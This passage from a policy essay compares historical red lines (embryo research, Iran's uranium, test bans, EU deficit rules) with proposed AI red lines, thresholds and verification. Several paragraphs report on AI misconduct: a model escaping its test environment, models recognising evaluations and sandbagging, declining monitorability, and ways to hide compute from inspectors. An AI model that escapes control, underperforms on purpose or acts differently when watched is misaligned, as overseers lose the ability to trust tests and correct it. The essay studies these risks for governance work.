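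They have responded by asking for a different number. The UK regulator, the HFEA, has recommended letting researchers apply, case by case, to grow embryos for up to 28 days, which would require Parliament to change the law, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The Health Council of the Netherlands has also recommended 28 days. In a British public dialogue, 70 people spent 15 hours on the question, and most supported some extension or modification if the law regulated it well, according to BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*.

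These proposals put a different kind of pressure on the line from the kind Altman describes. They go to a legislature in public, and none of them depends on growing an embryo to day 15 to test whether the regulator will object. Like the old limit, the new one is tied to a stage of development, because the structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord finishes forming around day 28. BBC Science Focus reports that some researchers oppose asking for any change because they fear that reopening the debate could lead to tighter restrictions, and this fear helps to protect the present limit.

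The word "embryo" is the weak point. Scientists can now make embryo-like structures from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, and counting days does not show whether such a structure is an embryo. Warnock's committee had no reason to define the difference in 1984.

### Israel's line on 20 percent uranium

Netanyahu's 2012 red line on Iran also depended on a number, but his listeners had to work it out themselves. Earlier that year, *The Thin Red Line* (Tandler, 2012) described considerable speculation about where the Obama administration's red lines lay. Obama held that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon, while Netanyahu held that it must not have the capability to make one. Hymans and Gratias compare the two positions and argue that Netanyahu implicitly treated a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium as essentially equivalent to a bomb. The IAEA uses that term for roughly the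 amount of material that one bomb requires.

A red line at nuclear "capability" is stricter than one at a weapon but much less specific, since any country with physicists and uranium has some capability. At the UN, Netanyahu made the line a point on a scale. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Netanyahu*, he drew it just below the "final stage" on his picture of a bomb, where Iran would be 90 percent of the way to enough weapons-grade material. The figure was confusing because 90 percent is also the usual purity of weapons-grade uranium. Kimball, Thielmann and Davenport wrote in *Netanyahu's Iran Nuclear Timeline* that his meaning "was not immediately clear". Altman and Miller distinguish explicitness from precision, and the speech was explicit but not precise.

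Analysts who converted the drawing into kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent put the line at about 200 to 250. BICOM, a British organisation that provides briefings on Israel, estimated 225, enough to yield the 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb. Iran's usable stock doubled from just over 90 kilograms in August 2012 to 182 the following May, but rose by only 14 in the next six months, staying just under the lowest estimate.

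That is how a government would behave if it were trying to stay below the line. But Iran had already converted part of its stock into reactor fuel by August, a month before the speech, so the speech can at most have given Iran a reason to keep converting and a figure to stay under. Iran also had cause to fear an Israeli attack without any speech, although it had defied earlier Israeli red lines on its programme. The line probably affected the level of the stock in 2013, but nobody outside the Iranian government can say by how much.

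Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, thinks the early effort to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on setting a red line. He attributes this to a preference for tangible indicators, which during the Cold War had drawn attention away from what the Soviet Union wanted. The new centrifuges at Natanz support his criticism, because they didn't change the one number everyone was watching.

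### The case for leaving a line vague

Some strategists prefer not to give a number, because an adversary that knows exactly where the line is will go right up to it without being punished. A precise line also binds the government that sets it. If the line is 225 kilograms, the government must decide how to respond to 226, and it may end up fighting a war over a trivial breach or being humiliated for avoiding one. The political scientist Scott Sagan calls a related danger the commitment trap. Vagueness can also help rivals sign the same text, as it did with the Global Call.

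Singh (2012), in *Defining Our Red Lines*, took the opposite view two weeks after Netanyahu's speech. He argued that red lines exist to help diplomacy and prevent conflict, and that defining them matters more as Iran gets closer to a weapon. He added that Iran had proceeded carefully to reach that point. A careful opponent is best able to use exact information about where to stop.

A small calculation helps show which parts of the argument for vagueness are right and which are wrong. Suppose the addressee can advance up to 130 units, gains 1 for each unit, and suffers a penalty if it passes the line. If the line is clearly at 100, the addressee stops there whenever the expected penalty is more than 30, the extra gain from continuing to 130. Now suppose the addressee knows only that the line is somewhere between 80 and 120, with every point equally likely.

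| Expected penalty | Clear line at 100 | Vague line, 80 to 120 | Clear line at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | goes to 130 | goes to 130 | goes to 130 |
| 30 to 50 | stops at 100 | goes to 130 | goes to 130 |
| Above 50 | stops at 100 | stops at 80 | stops at 80 |

In this model, the vague line gives exactly the same results as a clear line at 80, so vagueness is only a way of being stricter without declaring the stricter limit. When the threat is strong, both produce more restraint than the clear line at 100, as defenders of the vague line expect. When the threat is weaker, both fail while the line at 100 holds.

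The declarer's real gain from vagueness is the freedom to do nothing when the other side reaches 85. The addressee can foresee that and will treat the penalty as less likely. It may also worry that the declarer will decide afterwards that the line was at 75, which raises r, the risk of punishment despite compliance. Iran stayed below the lowest estimate in 2013, which is compatible with the bottom row of the table, but a clear line at 200 kilograms might have had the same effect.

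A better argument for some vagueness, missing from the table, is that nobody can list every forbidden act in advance. A line made only of exact triggers will be incomplete as soon as someone invents a new route. A general clause prohibiting "equivalent" acts can cover what the list missed. It will also cause disputes, so it works best as a supplement to the exact triggers and with a judge both sides accept.

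### Compute or capability

For AI, the trigger that is easiest to count is the computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and a critic with the same records should get roughly the same answer. But the rule still needs definitions, such as whether the computation used to train a large model counts toward the total for a small model trained on its outputs.

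Like Warnock's 14-day limit, a compute threshold is easy to count, but it goes out of date. A human embryo takes as long to form a primitive streak today as it did in 1984, so day 14 still marks the same stage. The amount of computation needed for a given ability keeps changing. Suppose that some dangerous ability takes 10^25 FLOP to train this year, that the limit is set there, and that training becomes three times as efficient every year. The same ability will then take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in two years and under 4 × 10^23 in three, which is less than a twenty-fifth of the limit. The regulator could lower the limit by two-thirds each year to keep up, but it would then cover more and more developers, most of them training harmless models.

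Capability thresholds avoid this problem because they refer to the danger itself, however the developer produced it, but they need more judgement. A contributor to *Smokey, this is not 'Nam*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI progress comes through many small improvements and is uneven across skills, so there is no obvious place for a clear line. Models can also do extremely well on benchmarks long before they pose the danger the line is meant to prevent.

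Developers' own thresholds have already proved unclear. In July 2026, after OpenAI had confirmed that its model had escaped from its test environment, safety experts could say only that the company may have crossed its internal red lines, as Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026). According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the company never defines the safeguards that its "critical" standard requires.

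Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which developers must run tests, and a capability threshold to decide what happens next. An outdated compute figure then does less damage because it only determines who gets examined, though it still has to be low enough to include the models that need testing. The EU follows a version of this approach. A developer can argue that its model is safe despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below that threshold.

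### Making a biological-weapons line testable

The Beijing scientists said that no AI system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction. Applied to biology, that line would produce an argument about almost any capable model. The developer could say that the model only repeats textbooks, and a critic could answer that a patient tutor who knows the textbooks is a substantial help. A more testable version might read:

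> A developer may not use or release a model that raises novices' success rate on a set laboratory task by 20 percentage points or more. The novices have a biology degree but have never worked with viruses. A comparison group uses only the search engines and software that existed on 1 January 2022. The developer tests the most capable version of the model, with its refusals removed, before staff use it for other work.

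Each detail makes the verdict easier to agree on, at a price.

| Detail | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with a biology degree | Settles whom "anyone" means | Ignores help to experts, who may be nearer to success |
| Comparison group | Separates the model's help from a search engine's | Doubles the number of people in the trial |
| Tools from a fixed date | A model can't pass merely because rival models are as dangerous | Old tools get harder to reproduce each year |
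| Set laboratory task | Testers can use a harmless substitute and score it pass or fail | Skill at the substitute may not match skill at the real thing |
| 20 percentage points | Replaces "substantially" | A developer can aim for 19 |
| Refusals removed, before internal use | The developer can't test a weaker version than the one it has | Treats a well-guarded model like an unguarded one |

The 20 points also leave room for dispute, because a trial only estimates the true rise. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 10 percent succeed without the model and 30 percent with it. The measured rise is 20 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 31. The developer will cite the low end and its critics the high end, so the rule should state in advance which figure counts.

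If the upper end of the interval counts, a model passes a trial of that size only when the measured rise is below about 10 points. With 400 people in each group, it can pass with a measured rise of nearly 15 points, so developers have a reason to pay for large trials. If the lower end counts, they have a reason to run small trials, because a wide interval makes it hard to prove that a model has crossed the line.

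Publishing every detail creates another problem, because a developer that knows the exact task can train its model to fail at it while leaving the related skills intact. Regulators could publish the rule and keep the task secret until the day of the test, as school examiners do. They would have to accept some argument afterwards about whether the task was fair.

Choosing 20 points over 15 or 25 is arbitrary, as was Warnock's choice of 14 days, but it has less to support it. The primitive streak appears at about day 14, whereas nothing specific happens when a model's help to novices passes 20 points. A developer whose model scores 21 can therefore argue for a limit of 25 more easily than a scientist can argue for a limit of 15 days.

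## Verifiability: whether a crossing would be seen and believed

Most of the conduct that AI red lines would restrict happens on private computers. For example, a developer might promise that its model will improve novices' results in a trial by less than 20 percentage points. The same developer runs the trial, owns the model and employs everyone who knows the result. However carefully regulators word such a limit, it does little unless someone outside the company can learn the real figure.

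A red line is verifiable to the extent that outsiders could detect a crossing, attribute it to whoever was responsible, and prove both publicly. On 22 September 1979, an American satellite built to spot nuclear explosions recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa, the pattern that a bomb makes in the atmosphere. A White House panel of scientists judged that it was probably something else, while many intelligence analysts and weapons scientists thought it was a bomb, most likely an Israeli one. No government has admitted to a test, and more than 45 years later nobody has publicly proved what the satellite detected.

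In the inequality (pq − r)C > G, p is the chance that outsiders notice a crossing, trace it correctly and persuade others. If they have a 90 percent chance of noticing it, then an 80 percent chance of tracing it and a 70 percent chance of persuading others, p is only about 0.5. Intelligence agencies are often weakest at persuasion, since publishing their evidence would expose how they got it. Inspectors can be persuasive but unable to say who was responsible. After the sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, UN inspectors confirmed that sarin had been used, but their mandate did not let them say who used it.

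### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined and secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

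In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US government raised the matter publicly within a year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this explanation plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause of the outbreak in 1992. Two years later the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day. Western governments had suspected the truth almost from the start, but it took them more than a decade to prove it.

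Inspectors would also have struggled to tell legal work from illegal work. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, and the convention allows work on dangerous agents for protective purposes. The difference is often the quantity and the intention.

The suspicion was mutual. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were also running a secret programme, although President Nixon had ended theirs in 1969. Without inspections, neither side could show that it was complying.

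### Tests that shake the ground

Nuclear tests are much easier to detect. A large underground explosion sends seismic waves around the world, which other countries can detect without access to the test site. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has a network of around 300 stations that detect seismic waves and sound in the air and oceans, and sample the air for radioactive material.

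Stations on several continents recorded North Korea's first test, in October 2006, even though its yield was less than a kiloton and the network was still only partly built. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon, which helps distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Attribution was easy because North Korea announced this test and the five that followed, the last in September 2017.

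This visibility did not stop North Korea. After its first nuclear test, the Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded an end to testing, but North Korea tested five more times. Its leaders thought a working bomb was worth the penalty, even though the tests were almost certain to be detected.

The large nuclear powers stopped testing before most of the monitoring network existed, so these two cases don't show that monitoring produces restraint. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. A government that has no more tests planned gives up little by hosting a seismometer. Restraint clearly came first and made monitoring possible in 1986, when the Soviet Union had paused testing and Mikhail Gorbachev let American scientists install instruments near its main test site in Kazakhstan.

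The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is better evidence for the opposite order. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect one another's tests from a distance. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections, and went on to carry out more than a thousand.

Monitoring and agreement probably each made the other easier. Each side could physically detect some of the other's activity without permission, which made a first limit possible, and governments that had accepted a limit were more willing to allow closer monitoring. The biological ban had no such starting point. Diplomats accepted it without inspectors partly because many of them thought the weapons had little military value, so the two treaties differ in more than their monitoring.

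The moratorium on testing is now under strain. The 1996 treaty has never come into force, because eight of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so and a ninth, Russia, has withdrawn its ratification. Until it comes into force, nobody can demand an on-site inspection. In October 2025 Donald Trump ordered American nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said days later that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosion.

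In February 2026, American officials accused China of carrying out a small secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of muffling such explosions to hide them. China denied it. The organisation that runs the monitoring network said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, on that day. They were far below the level of about 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can reliably identify a test, and the organisation could not tell from its own data what had caused them. Very small nuclear tests therefore present the same problem as biological weapons, because a country can be accused and deny it without public proof.

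### Testing what a model can do

A dangerous ability stays hidden in a model until someone elicits it, so evaluators have to test for it. A model that successfully guides novices through a laboratory task has the ability, but a failed test doesn't show that the model lacks it. The testers may have prompted the model badly, given it too few tools, or left in place refusals that a determined user could remove.

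*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, July 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, accepts that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. In one competition, participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. Evaluators can search harder, for instance by slightly altering the model's internal weights, but they cannot know what they have missed.

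This matters for how regulators write the trigger. If developers may release any model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, they gain from testing badly. But if they must first prove that a model is safe, they may never be able to release a highly capable one. Several developers already report that their tests no longer rule out a high risk of biological or cyber misuse. A regulator could take a middle course by requiring extra safeguards as soon as tests fail to rule out a dangerous ability, and prohibiting release once someone has demonstrated it.

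Models can also recognise tests. A model that does so might behave better than usual, or it might hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Casper and colleagues recount that when the safety organisation Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it was being tested, and Apollo decided that its results were not reliable evidence of how the model would behave otherwise. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately built a cruder form of test recognition into the company's diesel cars, with software that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars on ordinary roads, and AI evaluators are similarly trying to make tests that a model cannot tell from real work.

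Testing before release leaves many questions unanswered, so later evidence also matters. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. How well monitoring works depends on a system's monitorability. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as the degree to which people can tell from the system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

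Monitorability appears to be declining. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release model tests, that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). A regulator could therefore become less able to detect crossings of a red line within a year, even if the red line itself stays the same.

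The monitor is now often another AI model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. This lets a company watch far more activity than its staff could. But someone has to check the monitor, and Casper and colleagues warn that human operators may struggle to do so.

### Counting chips

Large-scale training is closer to a nuclear test. It takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill buildings and draw a lot of power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that computation is easy to quantify and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

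*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors have to check that a developer has accurately declared how it uses its chips, for instance by re-running part of a training run to see whether it gives the claimed result. They also have to rule out undeclared use, in both known and hidden data centres. The paper describes six methods, called layers because each could in principle verify compliance by itself.

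| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Log what each chip does | Unsolved technical problems, and chips from suppliers the inspectors may not trust |
| Network taps | Read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that declared work adds up to the total activity | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
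| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spy on the other side | Hard to prove to third parties |

The hardware layers could leave the least room for doubt, but without much more research, a determined state could probably get around them. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but their results would be less certain. Baker and colleagues also mention a rule from nuclear inspections under which refusing to cooperate can itself count as a violation. Under such a rule, a government that bars inspectors commits a breach everyone can see, whatever it is hiding.

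*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system in detail. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and would have exceeded the limit. MIRI's researchers set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

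To enforce the limits, the coalition would trace existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence and surprise inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

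Rough arithmetic helps explain the 16-chip limit. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP, which is too slow to be much use to a cheat. They would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, however, so a small hidden group of chips could carry out the runs that are supposed to need approval. About 1,000 hidden chips could complete a forbidden run in a month. If the ban began at 10^26 FLOP instead, a cheat would have to hide nearly 100,000 chips to finish as quickly. A stricter compute limit is therefore harder to verify, because a smaller and less conspicuous data centre is enough to break it.

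Cheats could also rent computers in a country outside the agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one remedy, in which developers notify a government or an international body before a large training run and cloud companies check the notification before supplying the computing power. This works only where cloud companies are required to make that check.

Better algorithms would also make the MIRI draft's compute limits obsolete, so the draft restricts research as well, including research that would make the agreement harder to verify. The coalition would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance with the research restrictions, because a new training method may exist only in a few people's heads and on their laptops. In effect, the compute limits resemble the nuclear test ban, but they lose their value if the research restrictions, which resemble the biological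 weapons ban, fail. Scher and colleagues want the research restrictions to be as narrow as possible, and concede that advances in AI could make the whole agreement less effective.

### Seeing inside a company

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and counting chips won't show what the model is doing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident in July, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on things that no test of the model covers, such as whether the company monitors every internal use and what it does when a monitor raises a concern. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But AISI, which had less to gain, also wrote in *Towards technical best practice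 for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that risks were now emerging during development.

In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to what their own employees have. That month, more than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter on what would make such evaluations believable.

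Some of the letter's conditions concern detecting a crossing. Evaluators should have the same access to systems, data and premises as senior staff who do comparable work, and be able to talk to employees one to one. Companies should also admit several evaluating organisations with different expertise. Other conditions concern proving findings to the public. Evaluators should not belong to the companies, do other significant business with them or take payment that depends on their findings. They should be able to report directly to the board and publish their evidence, with only temporary redactions for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The conditions also include protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues when the findings are unflattering.

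GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Evaluators would first examine how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models are aligned.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. No law had required the promise, so outsiders could criticize the shortfall but not force OpenAI to correct it.

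Others doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of them have close ties to AI companies through donors and former jobs. One of the letter's signatories, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties don't prove bias, and a former employee may know best where to look. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* raises the harder problem that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to go easy on the company. AEF-1, the standard the letter recommends, cannot remove that reason as long as the company decides whom to invite. A regulator could remove it by choosing the evaluators itself, but AISI says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

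Employees can report breaches that visitors never see. If 200 people know about a breach and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18 percent. In practice, employees' decisions are not independent. Secrecy and fear kept nearly all of the tens of thousands of people who worked in the Soviet biological programme quiet for 15 years. Staff at an American AI company run much smaller risks, but they may have shares to lose. As AI systems take over more of the work, fewer humans will also know what the company is doing.

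### What an alarm is worth

Monitors also report crossings that never happened. In August 1997, American officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya, but the tremor they had detected was an earthquake under the Kara Sea. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. Many seismologists disagreed, because the hard rock under the Soviet site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so Soviet explosions looked larger than they were.

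Suppose inspectors check 1,000 data centres, 100 of which have broken a limit. They catch 80 percent of the violators and wrongly accuse 5 percent of the rest.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit broken | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Limit kept | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 alarms, 80 are real, so an alarm means a 64 percent chance of a real crossing. If every alarm triggered an automatic penalty, more than a third of the penalties would fall on operators who had done nothing wrong. The share of false alarms rises as more operators comply with the limit. If only 1 percent of the data centres had broken it, just 14 percent of the alarms from the same inspections would be real.

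Automatic punishment would still deter, because a violator faces an 80 percent chance of punishment and a complier only 5 percent, which makes pq − r equal to 0.75. But after a mistaken punishment, an innocent company might lose its business, and an innocent state might leave the agreement or retaliate. The enforcer may therefore be reluctant to switch the automatic penalty on at all. If inspectors checked every month with the same error rate, an operator that always complied would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

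If a separate team with the same accuracy re-examines every data centre that sets off an alarm, and both teams have to agree, a confirmed alarm has a 97 percent chance of being real, up from 64 percent with one check. But the inspectors now miss 36 of the 100 violators instead of 20. The two checks must also have different weaknesses. A second seismologist who made the same assumption about Soviet rock would have repeated the first one's error.

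An alarm alone can therefore justify an automatic response that is easy to undo, such as an immediate inspection or a short pause in training. But a penalty that would ruin a company or start a conflict should wait until a different kind of evidence confirms the crossing.

### Inspections and secrets

In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat and would put commercial and biodefence secrets at risk. The objection about secrets is even stronger for AI, where the main secret is a file of model weights that an inspector could steal by copying it.

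The British think tank Chatham House says China cannot accept outsiders having access to confidential weights and training processes, and considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both China and the United States at present. Scher and colleagues admit that verification under their own draft could leak sensitive information. Even the locations and computing capacity of data centres may help a rival plan an attack.

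Most proposed answers try to let inspectors learn one fact and nothing else. Confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips, lets a developer and an evaluator run a program they have both agreed on. The developer supplies its weights and the evaluator supplies its questions, and both see the result without seeing each other's data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that some governments could probably break this protection.

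Inspectors could also fit tamper-detecting meters that record how much power the chips use and how much data they exchange. These readings reveal very little, but for the same reason they cannot show what the chips are computing. For the most sensitive tests, rival states could build a neutral data centre and guard it together. All of these methods require trust in the equipment rather than the inspector, so both sides would have to examine the designs for hidden back doors.

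Inside a company, secrecy should be easier to manage, because embedded evaluators can work under its security rules without taking the model off its machines. The company may still use secrecy as an excuse to hide results. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, and a developer could stretch that phrase to cover an embarrassing result unless someone else decides whether the redaction is justified.

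Experts disagree on whether verification hardware could ever satisfy rival states. The most optimistic estimate reported by the UN Scientific Advisory Board is that production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it can't be done. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way round every obstacle they identified, but much of the equipment doesn't exist yet and nobody has seriously tried to defeat it. Governments that wanted to verify an AI limit in 2027 would have to depend mainly on interviews, informants and spies. Those methods took until 1989 to expose Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme.

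## Consequences fixed in advance, and who imposes them

In 2003, official statistics showed that France and Germany were borrowing more than EU rules allowed, and nobody disputed it. A treaty provided for fines, yet neither country paid anything. Proof that someone has crossed a red line matters only if someone else is then willing to impose the consequence, and by that time doing so often seems not worthwhile.

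### Taking away the later choice

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. Once enough people have built houses, letting the houses flood is worse than building the dams, so the government gives in. People can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and build.

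Precommitment means arranging things beforehand so that the enforcer can't back down later, or won't want to. Take again the enforcer that would lose 15 by punishing and only 5 by backing down. If it has posted a bond of 12 that it forfeits by backing down, it would lose 17 instead of 5, so it will punish. Even without a bond, it will punish if the penalty is mild enough that it would lose only 4 by imposing it. Or it can give the decision to someone who loses nothing by punishing.

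A consequence is *automatic* if it takes effect once the trigger occurs, unless someone acts to stop it. It is *delegated* if a separate body with its own mandate, such as a court or a public prosecutor, decides. It is *discretionary* if whoever declared the line decides after the event what to do, as Israel would have done over Iran's uranium in 2013.

Even automatic consequences depend on people leaving them in place. In 2011, the US Congress gave a committee a few months to agree on $1.2 trillion of deficit reduction. If it failed, defence and domestic programmes would face automatic cuts that both parties wanted to avoid. The committee failed anyway, and the cuts began in March 2013. Congress then softened them in a series of budget deals.

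The size of the penalty matters too. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to spare the thief. In 1830, bankers, who were the victims of forgery, petitioned Parliament to abolish the death penalty for it because juries were so reluctant to convict. They expected a lighter penalty to protect them better.

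### The EU's deficit limit

The Maastricht Treaty, which European governments signed in 1992, limited annual budget deficits to 3 percent of GDP. Guy Abeille, a French budget official, later said he and a colleague had come up with the number in less than an hour in 1981, with no theory behind it. But it was specific, and statisticians measured every government's deficit against it each year.

Germany wanted automatic fines because it feared that other governments would borrow recklessly once they shared a currency with it. France and others insisted on a political decision. Under the compromise, the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, the European Commission would recommend each step and the finance ministers would vote on it. A government that kept failing to act would have to make a deposit of 0.2 percent of GDP, plus a tenth of the amount by which its deficit exceeded the limit, up to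 a total of 0.5 percent. After two years the deposit would normally become a fine. Germany's deficit in 2003 was about 4 percent, so its first deposit would have been more than €6 billion.

By the autumn of 2003, France and Germany were both in their second year above the 3 percent deficit limit. The Commission recommended giving them formal notice, the last step before sanctions, but would have allowed them until 2005 to comply. The ministers voted on 25 November. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case, though not on their own, and some of the remaining governments had deficit problems too. The recommendations did not get the required majority. Over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain, the ministers put the procedure on hold and accepted promises from both countries to get below the limit by 2005.

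The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice. In July 2004, the court ruled that ministers could vote down the Commission's recommendations, but could not suspend the procedure or rewrite their earlier demands outside the rules. It annulled the part of their decision that did so, but it could not make them vote for sanctions. In 2005, governments revised the pact to allow longer deadlines and more exceptions. Ministers closed both cases in 2007 without fining either country.

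After the debt crisis that began in Greece, the EU tried again to make fines harder to stop. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends for a euro country takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes against it within ten days. The first real test came in 2016, when ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The Commission then had to recommend a fine, and it set the amount at zero. That year its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said France had received leniency "because it is France". The reform had made the ministers' approval nearly automatic, so the political decision moved to the Commission.

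A fine also makes a deficit larger, which is another reason not to impose one. In 2024, the EU cut the fine to at most 0.05 percent of GDP every six months, partly because officials hoped they could actually use a smaller one. Until then, it had never fined a government for its deficit. It had, however, imposed small fines on Spain (€18.93 million in 2015) and Austria (€26.8 million in 2018) for a plain factual offence, the misreporting of figures by regional authorities.

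The limit still had some effect. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender of the International Monetary Fund found in *Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018) that deficits clustered around the limit, with fewer large deficits than they would have expected without it, but also fewer surpluses. Governments apparently cared about the number even though the fines were not credible, perhaps because voters and lenders did.

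### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. The Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore UN sanctions. The negotiators therefore reversed the effect of the veto, in a procedure known as snapback:

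1. A participant notifies the UN Security Council that another is failing significantly to keep its commitments.
2. The council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted.
3. Any permanent member can veto that resolution, including the one that complained.
4. If the council has not adopted the resolution when the 30 days are up, the old sanctions return.

Britain, France or the United States could therefore restore the sanctions alone, and no other country could stop it. The enforcer no longer had to gather votes after a breach, which the Commission had failed to do in 2003.

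Snapback was an all-or-nothing penalty, though, which made it useless against small breaches. Iran declared in the text of the deal that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so using snapback would probably end the agreement. When Iran slightly exceeded the 130-tonne limit on its heavy water stock twice in 2016, the other parties resolved this by having it ship the excess abroad.

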